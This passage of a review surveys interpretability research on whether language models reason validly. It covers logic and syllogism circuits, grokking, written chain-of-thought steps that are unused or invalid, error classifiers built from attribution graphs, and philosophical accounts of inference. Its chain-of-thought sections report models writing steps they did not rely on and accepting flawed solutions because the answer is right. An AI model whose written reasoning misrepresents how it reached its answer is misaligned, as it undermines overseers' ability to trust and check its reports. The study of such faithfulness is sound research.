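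Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a state with one that should be equivalent if the account is correct. They believe the head in layer 4 writes the node three links above the goal. They replaced that head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that position, which should not have changed the model's answer. For paths of up to five links, such replacements preserved nearly all of the model's performance.

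On longer paths, the model also climbs from several other nodes at once and joins the resulting path segments. If that is not enough, it favours any child of the current node that has children of its own.

Climbing from child to parent is valid in every tree, because a goal reachable from the child is also reachable from the parent. Favouring certain children is only sometimes valid. If a node has two children and one is a dead end that isn't the goal, the path must go through the other. If both children lead further, the model is guessing. The same network therefore makes valid inferences on short paths but can guess on long ones.

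Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model on invented facts that obeyed a two-hop rule:

$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model learned its training questions in about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations never passed 9.2% in that time. With roughly 50 times as much training, that accuracy became almost perfect. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

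Wang and colleagues traced the model's states during the change. A state in the middle of the network represented the intermediate step, "Michelle", from the start. Replacing that state barely affected the answer at first but strongly affected it by the end. The model answered the training questions correctly throughout, and a probe would have found "Michelle" even while the model was mostly answering from memory, so only replacing the state revealed the change.

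The change plausibly happened because the rule takes less storage. The traced model was trained on 900 two-hop facts for every 100 single facts. Memorising them all means storing 1,000 items, while the two-hop circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 200 items.

Like the eight-layer model that could not look up a capital in its upper layers, this model could not apply its learned rule to facts it had seen only in isolation. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models with and without grokking follow the same path through the intermediate step, and that the circuit doesn't automatically apply to every fact a model has memorised.

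The gap disappeared when the task was to compare two people's ages. The model looked up both ages in the same lower layers and compared them in the upper layers, so it didn't need a second copy of any fact. Age had only 20 possible values, which makes 400 pairs, few enough to check the comparison for every pair.

In a harder version, the training data omitted some people's ages, and a proof of each answer had to go through two other people. The model scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But it had apparently worked out most of the missing ages during training and just compared them when it answered. A correct answer to a problem with a long proof does not mean that the model went through that proof to answer it.

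### Truth values in larger models

*A Implies B* (Hong, Luo and Dikkala, 2025) identified planning and reasoning circuits in a three-layer transformer trained on propositional logic, the logic of words such as "not", "or" and "if". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied four general-purpose models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The correct answer is "True".

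The researchers replaced the internal states for one part of the prompt with average values, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts in the prompt, so it does not just follow the order of the text.

Patching then showed that in the middle layers, influence shifts from the words "True" and "False" in the facts to the variables in the formula, most clearly in the Qwen models. Some heads also attend from the formula or the question back to those truth values. In Qwen, removing the heads involved lowered accuracy far more than removing others. In Mistral, removing unrelated heads also lowered accuracy greatly, so the result is weaker evidence of what the chosen heads do.

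Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. These made up about 75% of pairs for Qwen when the facts came first, but only 35–40% for Llama and Mistral. The results therefore describe successful attempts and don't explain the failures.

The task also tests less than its list of 11 logical rules suggests. Under De Morgan's law, one of the 11, "not A or not B" is equivalent to "not both A and B". A model can answer the sample prompt without this law by working out "not A" and "not B" and combining them. Each prompt also gives only one set of truth values, while a valid argument has to work for every set.

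### A circuit for syllogisms

A syllogism's conclusion can follow from its two premises whether or not they are true. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model succeeds if it scores C above B. To corrupt the prompt, the researchers replaced the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises.

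Patching and related methods revealed a process with four parts:

1. Some heads favour B, repeating the first premise.
2. Other heads detect that B has appeared twice.
3. A head in layer 11 lowers the score of B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the prompt.

The circuit restored the model's full performance when the researchers ablated all the other heads. It also worked with numbers instead of letters and with "each ... is" instead of "all ... are".

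When the terms were real words instead of letters, the circuit alone was enough for true premises, but not for premises like "All pilots are people. All people are blond." The first term shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond". Changing that term made almost no difference to the average score gap with letters, but shrank it by 0.66 on average with words. The researchers attribute this to heads that bring in world knowledge.

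They also tested all 15 syllogisms that are valid without extra assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model was at least 60% accurate. On another form, the model was only 4% accurate. The circuit therefore also works for some other forms, but the model has nothing like a general method for syllogisms.

### Valid conclusions as by-products

The syllogism circuit suppresses a repeated term and copies one that remains. Chan and colleagues imagine a model that works similarly, with only the two mechanisms described earlier, one that picks out the unrepeated name and one that copies the words that followed it. Given the premises "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner" and "Ann had lunch", the model outputs the valid conclusion "Sam made dinner" without using any logic.

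This would be a real causal mechanism, and causal tracing would confirm it. If a researcher made the model suppress "Sam" instead of "Ann", the output would change to "Ann had lunch". But no step depends on the word "if", which is what makes the argument valid. The circuits therefore produce the same kind of conclusion with other connecting words:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Output | Valid? |
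|---|---|---|---|
| Ann had lunch and Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Ann had lunch if and only if Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Ann did not have lunch | Sam made dinner | Yes |
| Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner | Sam made dinner | Ann had lunch | No |

Most of the real base models that Chan and colleagues tested behaved as predicted. A few gave the predicted invalid conclusion less often, but they tended to produce other irrelevant or invalid conclusions instead, such as "Ann had dinner", so the lower rate doesn't necessarily show logical skill.

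Chan and colleagues object to calling a base model's invalid conclusions "reasoning errors", because base models learn to continue text rather than to answer correctly. A textbook, for example, may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake, and a base model that imitates it is doing what it was trained to do. They also warn against generalising from base models, a warning that also covers the syllogism study, which they list among the work limited to such models.

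The example is more persuasive than the argument from training. A model trained only to predict text could still learn a valid rule if that rule predicted the text well. A model trained to give correct answers can also learn a shortcut, as the arithmetic model that ignored changes of sign did, so researchers have to examine the mechanism in either case.

### When a mechanism counts as a rule

One could reply that logical rules also ignore meaning. Modus ponens takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", whatever the sentences are about. If a mechanism does this for every "p" and "q", it seems fair to say it follows the rule.

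A valid rule can work on form alone, as the reply says, but a model that succeeds on every instance of modus ponens may still be using a different rule. The two circuits in Chan and colleagues' example follow a broader rule: given a sentence that links two clauses, and one of those clauses, conclude the other. That rule succeeds whenever modus ponens applies, but it also produces fallacies. To tell the two rules apart, researchers need cases where modus ponens does not apply.

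The syllogism circuit needs the same kind of test. Consider this prompt:

> Some nurses are smokers. Some smokers are astronauts. Therefore, some nurses are

A mechanism that suppresses the repeated term and copies the last one would answer "astronauts", which does not follow from the premises. All 15 forms in the syllogism study were valid, so they could not reveal this mistake. A fair test would also let the model answer that no conclusion follows.

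Many newer models can recognise invalid syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) asked 14 models to judge 160 syllogisms. Six models were more than 95% accurate, which is hard to explain by copying terms, but the average was 81.7% and five models scored below 70%. The study tested only the models' answers, so it doesn't show how the best models reached them.

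Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, combined such a test with interventions. They varied whether an argument was valid and whether its conclusion was true in the real world. Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 61% |
| Invalid argument | 68% | 98% |

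The model often rejected valid arguments for false conclusions, such as "some dogs are cats", and accepted invalid ones for true conclusions. Inside the model, the direction separating "valid" from "invalid" verdicts was similar to the one separating "true" from "false". At some late layers, adding or subtracting the true–false direction flipped a large share of the validity verdicts.

Another intervention reduced the influence of a conclusion's plausibility on the model's verdicts by about four-fifths, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. World knowledge is therefore not the only obstacle to judging an argument's form correctly. These interventions acted on the state just before the verdict, so they do not show the steps that led to it.

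An argument's final answer can also influence how models trained to reason at length assess the argument. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a 2026 study of such models, a probe distinguished valid from invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy. But when a flawed solution ended in the right answer, the probe's reading tended to drift towards "valid" as the model assessed the solution.

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) provides a task better suited to testing for a rule. Its 10,752 items combine different subject matter and wordings with valid and invalid forms. For the premise "If it rained, the street is wet", the four basic forms are:

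| | Second premise is about the rain | Second premise is about the street |
|---|---|---|
| Affirms | It rained, so the street is wet: valid | The street is wet, so it rained: invalid |
| Denies | It did not rain, so the street is not wet: invalid | The street is not wet, so it did not rain: valid |

This design suggests a causal test in which a researcher changes only the internal state that records whether the second premise is about the rain or the street. Switching that state from rain to street should change the verdict from "valid" to "invalid" when the premise affirms, and from "invalid" to "valid" when it denies. A state that carried only the verdict "invalid" would push both answers in the same direction.

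## Written reasoning steps: which are used and which are valid

When a model solves a problem in writing, anyone can check its steps without decoding its internal states. But the text does not show whether the model relied on those steps. A model *uses* a written step if its later steps or its answer depend on that step's content. A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the steps before it.

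A step can have either property without the other. Suppose a model has to add 38 and 47:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Used | It writes "38 + 40 = 78, 78 + 7 = 85" and gets its answer, 85, from these steps. | It writes "38 + 40 = 88, 88 + 7 = 95" and answers 95. |
| Unused | It writes "38 + 40 = 78, 78 + 7 = 85" but had already settled on 85. | It writes "38 + 40 = 88, 88 + 7 = 95" and answers 85. |

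In the invalid solutions, the mistake is in the first step, since 95 does follow from 88 + 7.

The two valid solutions look the same on the page, so only an experiment on the model can tell them apart. In *Schrödinger's CoT* (CoT is short for chain of thought), Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) compare this to a person who has to show their work for 4 + 7. The person may remember the answer and then write steps that justify it but did not produce it.

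### Testing whether a model uses its steps

A common way to test whether a model uses a written step is to edit the step's text and see whether the answer changes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead changed the model's internal states at the step. Their puzzles used made-up words, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

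For example, a puzzle might state that the teacher of Blim is Rusk, the neighbour of Rusk is Dofa and the neighbour of Tavik is Selmo. To find the neighbour of Blim's teacher, the model writes "Rusk" as its first step and then answers "Dofa". In a second version, Blim's teacher is Tavik, so the model writes "Tavik" as its first step. The researcher copies the model's state at "Tavik" into the original run, replacing its state at "Rusk". The written step is still "Rusk", but a model that uses the step should now answer "Selmo".

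The real puzzles had two to six hops. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted new answer in 76.9% of trials, and the rate stayed between 75% and 79% for every number of hops. When the researchers patched a random position outside the step, the model gave the predicted answer in only 11.3% of trials. The method probably could not have scored much higher than 76.9%, because only 83% of the answers changed as predicted even when the researchers patched the fact in the puzzle itself and let the model write all its steps again.

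The smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the predicted change in 54.8% of trials. The rate fell from 68.4% at two hops to 29.7% at six. These figures cover only puzzles the model solved correctly, so on the longer ones it often reached the right answer without depending on its written steps in the predicted way. It may have gone back to the facts in the puzzle, or the patch may not have worked. The rate declined similarly with text edits, which makes a failed patch a less likely explanation.

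Text editing gave higher rates than patching for both models. For Qwen3-4B it gave 88.2%, and on matched items the gap was 11.4 percentage points. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at about 20 points for two-hop puzzles compared with 7 for six-hop ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overestimates how much models use their steps and suggest treating its results as upper bounds.

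However, part of the gap may come from the patch, which changed the state at only one layer. The earlier layers still held the original word, and the model could have used it from there. The true rate may lie between the two measurements. Other text-based methods also leave uncertain what happens inside the model. For example, *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes each step separately and measures how the probability of every later step changes, but does not examine the internal mechanism.

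### Which earlier steps matter

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the text each step depends on. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models wrote out the equations, found that B is 5, and then that A is 6.

Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, linear probes read the value of B from the model's states about half the time and the value of A only 18% of the time. While the model was writing, the probes recovered both values almost perfectly, starting a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. It therefore seems to have computed the answer as it wrote.

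The researchers then patched in states from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the written equation "B = 2 + 3" changed the model's value for B. Patching the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect, although it had a weak effect in some other model families. The final answer depended mainly on the last written equation, "A = 1 + 5". In general, each step depended mainly on the one before it.

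The design makes this pattern more likely. Kudo and colleagues kept the text before each target fixed, so patching an early equation could not change the later ones. Once "A = 1 + 5" is written, it contains everything the model needs to finish. The model could still have used the original problem, but apparently did not. This is good evidence that models use their written steps on simple arithmetic of this kind.

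### When the test changes the mechanism

A model may also respond to the test itself. Kang and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on 256 additions of three-digit numbers. The working had a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They altered a digit in one step, for example changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", and checked whether the model continued with 641.

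Across five kinds of step, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original. At first sight, the model often does not use what it has written.

When the researchers let it continue writing, though, it usually pointed out the mistake. They read 60 continuations by hand:

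- In 44, the model acknowledged the error and corrected it.
- In 8, it gave the right answer without acknowledging that its steps led elsewhere.
- In 6, it added an unnecessary step to get back to the right answer, as in "252 + 175 = 252 + 500 − 325".
- In 2, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

If a model detects an altered number, it may stop relying on a step that it would normally use. To test this, Kang and colleagues froze the model's attention patterns. These are the results for the second sum:

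| Attention patterns | Model followed the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 21.1% |
| Frozen, taken from other altered runs | 14.7% |
| Frozen, taken from unaltered runs | 73.3% |

Freezing attention patterns from altered runs did not raise the rate, so freezing attention was not enough by itself. The model seems to use the second sum in ordinary runs, but less so when the number looks wrong. A few other steps showed the same effect, mostly less strongly.

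Text editing therefore underestimated how much the model used its written steps here, whereas Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane think it overestimated this in their puzzles. The difference may arise because a model can easily spot a wrong sum but has to search the puzzle to discover that a made-up word is wrong. If so, the rate of use measured on one task may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Right answers with invalid steps

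Measuring validity on a large scale requires problems whose working a program can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated maths word problems. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then ask for the number of organs in each marsh. The generator records which quantities each step should use. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (for example, 21 + 18 = 16), which keeps the numbers small.

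The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on problems that need up to 15 operations, each shown with valid working. A program then checked the model's working on new problems. It tested whether each symbol was defined, whether each step used the right quantities, whether the arithmetic was correct, and whether the last step defined the quantity in the question.

| Operations needed | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with invalid working |
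|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, just over half of the 750 invalid solutions had every symbol defined and every sum correct. Their mistakes showed only when compared with the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. In one example, the model had to add 7 to the number of organs in each owl but added it to the number of *cells* in each owl. Both numbers were 0, so the answer was still right.

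Most of the right answers in this group were right through similar luck. Of 377 cases in which a step used a wrong quantity, the error did not change the value in 234, and a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error in 119. Zeros are common in these problems, and about 15% of the answers are zero, so the 31.6% figure may be much higher than it would be for other kinds of maths.

Puduppully and colleagues did not test whether the model used these invalid steps. The model may well have used some of them, since a model that adds 7 to the wrong zero still depends on that zero. Their other experiments suggest that invalid working can help. They trained one model on solutions in which the first 30% of the sentences had their tokens in random order. None of its solutions passed the checks, but it answered 75% of the 15-operation problems correctly, compared with 25% for a model that gave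 its answer without any working.

Another model learned from solutions to unrelated problems. Asked how many animals were in a "Newt Nook", it wrote three steps about canned food and then gave the right number. This model did slightly worse than the model that wrote no steps, so the content of its steps was probably invalid and unused.

Valid steps can also be unnecessary. In problems with 20 operations, the researchers changed which quantity the question asked for and left the rest of the problem the same. The share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Most of those steps calculated quantities that only the original question needed.

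The checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them, so it misses some invalid steps. In one case, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. At 15 operations, 20 solutions passed every check but had wrong answers, all because of mistakes like this. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so each of these solutions must have contained an invalid step that the checker missed. The same mistake would go undetected if it happened to give the right answer.

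### Looking for signs of error inside the model

No program can reliably check reasoning in ordinary language in this way. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of error in the model's internal computation. Its method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, builds an attribution graph at the end of each written step and summarises it in numbers that measure, for example, how many features are active, how strongly they respond and how densely they connect. A classifier learns from these numbers to separate correct steps from incorrect ones.

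They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with transcoders in place of its MLPs, on three kinds of problem: arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), and maths word problems from GSM8K. For the two kinds of expression, they kept a step only if a larger language model and a program gave it the same label. For GSM8K, they used the larger model's labels alone. When people checked the labels for the expressions, they agreed with the larger model 84% of the time and with one another 87% of the time.

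They also discarded every step after the first error. A later step may follow correctly from a false number, as 95 follows from 88 + 7, so it is unclear whether to call such a step correct.

The scores below are the percent chance that a method rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Problems | Steps | Incorrect steps | New classifier | Best other method |
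|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The classifier was better than every alternative, but errors are so rare that it still raises many false alarms. When it catches 95% of the arithmetic errors, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. Out of 10,000 steps with 120 errors, it would flag 114 errors and nearly 3,700 correct steps. An unflagged step would have only about a 0.1% chance of being wrong, compared with 1.2% for steps overall.

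The signs of error did not transfer well between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on word problems scored 55.1 on arithmetic. Scores were below 50 in both directions between Boolean expressions and word problems. Training on all three sets together brought the scores back to 90.5 for arithmetic, 65.2 for Boolean expressions and 70.6 for word problems. A general sign of invalid inference should have transferred much better, so the classifier seems to learn what mistakes look like in each task.

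The method may not even be detecting how the model carries out the step. Zhao and colleagues also tried building the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the one in question. The score on word problems was as good as before, at 70.3, but the score on arithmetic fell from 92.5 to 86.0. The earlier graph might contain a plan for the next step, but it might also just reflect that the problem is difficult.

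#### Correcting two mistakes

The researchers used the graphs to correct two errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the graph for that step contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

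For −(5 + (4 × 9)), the model's last step was −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

These interventions are good evidence that the features influence which operation the model chooses. But the researchers picked each feature for its meaning, and the classifier mostly uses overall properties of the graph, so the two corrections do not show that those properties cause errors. They also do not provide a general fix, since suppressing multiplication would presumably cause an error in a step that needs it.

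### A model's own verdict on validity

A model can also judge reasoning, and researchers can look for that judgment in its internal states. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tests this with solutions that have the right answer but contain a deliberate flaw. In each case, either the question lacks a necessary premise, or the solution has its steps in the wrong order, omits an essential step or argues in a circle.

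Nine leading models each solved at least 94.7% of the problems. When they graded the flawed solutions, they marked down between 25.2% (OpenAI's o1) and 83.4% (Claude Fable 5) of them. Human participants managed 74.5% on a set of easier problems.

Some of these flaws do not make an argument invalid in the logician's sense. A conclusion still follows if its premises are reordered, and it may still follow if a step is omitted. A circular argument is trivially valid, because its premises cannot be true if its conclusion is false. The graders' instructions counted these as flaws, so the test comes closer to measuring whether a solution is a good proof than whether it is logically valid.

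The probe with 89% accuracy from the previous section was trained only on solutions that the model had graded correctly. The model's verdict on these solutions always matches the truth, so a probe could score well by detecting either one. The probe's accuracy fell below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted, so it seems to have detected something closer to the model's verdict than to the quality of the reasoning. Adding these flawed solutions to its training data hardly helped.

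The researchers then used patching to test what the verdict depends on. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made a copy of each with 1 added to the final answer. They patched the model's states at the altered answer into its run on the original, leaving the flawed steps unchanged. This changed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts from "valid" to "invalid" in the four models tested, which shows that the models had often accepted the reasoning because the answer was right.

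### What a correct label leaves out

More accurate classifiers and verdicts would be useful for finding errors, but they would not demonstrate that a model carried out its steps validly.

The labels in a classifier's data record whether each written step is correct, not how the model produced it. If the model writes "14 + 7 = 21", the label is "correct" whether the model added the numbers, remembered the sum or computed quus, a function that matches addition for small numbers. If the data contain only small numbers, a classifier can predict every label perfectly while treating these three methods alike, even though only addition would give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

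A model can also judge an argument correctly without having used it to reach its answer. Mr. Lacy, the basketball fan from the first section, could correctly judge that his conclusion follows from his premises, even though he reached it by a rule that permits any conclusion. Similarly, a model could take a shortcut to its answer and then correctly judge its written argument to be valid. Patching the internal state for "valid" might change that judgement, but it would not show how the model reached its answer.

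## What counts as inferring

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to draw a conclusion from premises, and each account would require different experimental evidence to show that a model does so.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) uses an everyday example. Someone wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet and choose their shoes accordingly.

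### Deviant causal chains

Two beliefs can cause a third without any reasoning, as Broome (2012) points out in *Comments on Boghossian*. This counts against the simplest account of inference, which is that the first two beliefs cause the third. If that account were right, causal tracing could find inferences directly.

Suppose Ann believes that it rained and that rain makes the streets wet. Together, these beliefs remind her of a song about rainy streets. She opens the window to sing it and sees that the streets are wet. Both beliefs helped cause her new belief that the streets are wet, but she formed it by looking rather than by inferring it from the other two. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because the causes produce the effect in the wrong way.

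A language model could contain a similar chain. Suppose the Dallas question comes with a list of possible answers, and "Austin" is second. The model's "Texas" state activates "second", because Texas is the second-largest US state, and the model picks the second answer. Changing the "Texas" state would change the output, but the model has not inferred anything about capitals.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

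Boghossian adds the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. Ann fails the condition because her belief that the streets are wet comes from seeing them.

The condition also allows for bad inferences. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, Boghossian (2019) says he is describing a psychological transition, which may be unjustified. A gambler who takes five losses in a row to support the conclusion that a win is due has made an inference, though a poor one. As Gottlieb and colleagues note, taking is something a person does, which helps explain why we hold people responsible for reasoning badly.

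One problem is that the word "because" again allows deviant chains. Ann might take her premises to support the conclusion, feel pleased with her logic, and open the window to celebrate. To exclude such cases, the condition must require that she draw the conclusion because of the support in the *right* way, but the condition was meant to explain what the right way is.

The taking condition may also be too strict for ordinary thought. Boghossian later acknowledged that the inference in the rain example, which is quick and effortless, does not seem to involve a separate state of taking. Wright (2012) argues for dropping the condition. He also points out that people can infer from a supposition, or from a claim they think is false, to expose its consequences. So someone can infer without believing either the premise or the conclusion.

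### Carroll's tortoise and the Dallas question

If taking means accepting a further statement, the condition faces a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept its conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept that the conclusion follows. Applied to Dallas, the tortoise would now accept:

> 1. Texas is the state containing Dallas.
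> 2. Austin is the capital of Texas.
> 3. If 1 and 2 are true, Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas.

The tortoise accepts all three statements and still does not conclude that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Achilles could add a fourth statement, that the conclusion follows from the first three, but the tortoise could accept that too without drawing the conclusion. At some point, a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without adding another premise.

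Boghossian avoids the regress by denying that taking requires an explicit representation. He suggests that following a rule may be a basic relation that nobody can analyse further, but this doesn't explain what a system would need to follow a rule.

The regress shows that a model need not represent statement 3, which expresses the rule. The conclusion does depend on statement 2, but a model may store that statement only in its weights.

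We can describe such a model in two ways. If the stored fact counts as a belief, the argument has both premises, though a researcher who looked only at the activations would find just one. Alternatively, the weights may contain a rule that leads from "Texas" to "Austin", in which case the model has only one premise and its argument is not valid as it stands.

### Rules built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, explain how a system can infer without any act of taking. They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. It has three conditions:

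1. Both states have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence has words.
2. The system's design includes a rule that leads from states with the first structure to states with the second.
3. No other factor is responsible for the transition.

For example, a system might go from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" because it is built to go from any thought of the form "X is an A N" to "X is an N". It doesn't need to represent this rule, so the regress doesn't arise.

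They support the account with an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. People saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This primed the conclusion "q". Flashing "q" instead did not prime "p", even though the sentence had mentioned both. People therefore seem to apply modus ponens unconsciously, without also affirming the consequent. Most of the base models that Chan and colleagues tested made both inferences, although that study measured written continuations, not priming.

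The account is surprisingly strict about the Dallas example. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider someone who goes from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured". They count this as an inference only if the person also has and uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise, they count it as an association. They also describe a system with a built-in routine that takes it from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". That system follows a rule, but not a logical one, because the rule applies only to that subject.

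By the same reasoning, a model whose weights turn "Texas" directly into "Austin" would not be inferring. To infer, it would need to first represent "Austin is the capital of Texas", then combine that with "Dallas is in Texas" by a rule that works for any city and state.

Some networks learn rules that are general in this way. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a transformer trained to follow chains of variable assignments in short programs. It began with shallow heuristics and later learned a mechanism that responds to a program's structure, regardless of the particular variables and values. Millière and Buckner leave open whether the transformer's internal states have the sentence-like format that a bare inferential transition requires.

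Smithies raises a more basic objection. Intuitively, a machine could manipulate symbols by their shape and always preserve validity without being a rational thinker that makes genuine deductive inferences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can reply that they are describing a psychological process, not what makes a thinker rational or a conclusion justified.

The account is also hard to refute, because a system can have a built-in rule that describes only a small share of what it does, as long as interference causes the exceptions. A researcher who blames a model's errors on interference should therefore identify the interfering component and show that the model follows the rule without it. Even then, the rule may be a bad one. Gottlieb and colleagues observe that the account allows a system to have affirming the consequent built in.

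### One cause behind many transitions

The philosopher Martin Davies made the most direct proposal about which causal organisation would be enough for a system to have an unstated rule. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies this proposal to language models.

Davies's account concerns tacit knowledge, which lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A database that contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge. A system conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, for whatever reason. Many rules can fit the same outputs, so conformity alone does not show which one a system uses.

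Budding illustrates the difference with two imaginary networks that give the locations of landmarks. Both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris". In the first network, one component is responsible for both answers, while the second network has memorised the answer to each prompt separately. Only the first could have tacit knowledge of where the tower is.

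Davies sets three constraints:

- **Semantic description:** the inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity:** transitions with the same pattern of meaning go through a "causal common factor".
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs share an internal property that engages this factor.

The second constraint suggests an intervention. Let $R$ be the set of inputs to which the rule applies. If a component $C$ is their common factor, and no other transitions use it, some change to it should have these effects:

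$$\begin{aligned} y(x \mid do(C := c')) &\neq y(x) && \text{for every } x \text{ in } R \\ y(x \mid do(C := c')) &= y(x) && \text{for every } x \text{ outside } R \end{aligned}$$

In the network that memorised its answers, changing one stored pair would alter only one answer.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet the third constraint. A network's pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share no exact property. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be close. In language models, words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the same processing can apply to them.

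Her main evidence is that Meng and colleagues edited a fact in a model, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and changed its answers to reworded questions while mostly preserving unrelated facts. She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over or affected other answers. Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact, so tracing may not reliably find the common factor. The common factor may not have a single location, since several layers can share a task and one neuron can take part in many tasks.

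A test that only rewords one fact is also fairly easy to pass. An inference needs a rule that handles different facts. For the Dallas question, one component might find the capital of whichever state the model has identified. Changing that component to find the state's largest city should turn "Austin" into "Houston" and "Sacramento" into "Los Angeles", without affecting answers to questions about languages. Gurnee and colleagues tested one concept across 16 functions and showed that one internal state for "France" can feed many transitions. Davies's criterion concerns the reverse case, where one transition handles many premises.

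Davies's criterion handles the earlier examples well. The route from "Texas" to the second answer on a list doesn't meet it, because no general way of finding capitals would explain that route. Chan and colleagues' imagined model would have tacit knowledge of a broader, invalid rule rather than of modus ponens, because the same two mechanisms also produce its fallacies. The criterion can be used to identify which rule a system has, and a logician can then check whether that rule is valid.

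### Behaviour before internals

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers should start with behaviour. They criticise attempts at propositional interpretability that find an internal state and check it against a list of features of belief, because such a list may not distinguish belief from acceptance. For example, a lawyer may accept for a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. To tell the difference, we would see whether the lawyer still acts on the claim when the context or the stakes change.

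They draw a parallel with research on electric fish. Scientists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body, but they learned only by watching the fish hunt that prey produce much narrower signals. When the scientists applied those narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede's advice on testing is good advice for causal tracing too. They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They would vary a model's training, prompts, tools and earlier conversation, and they would not assume that a result in one context holds in another.

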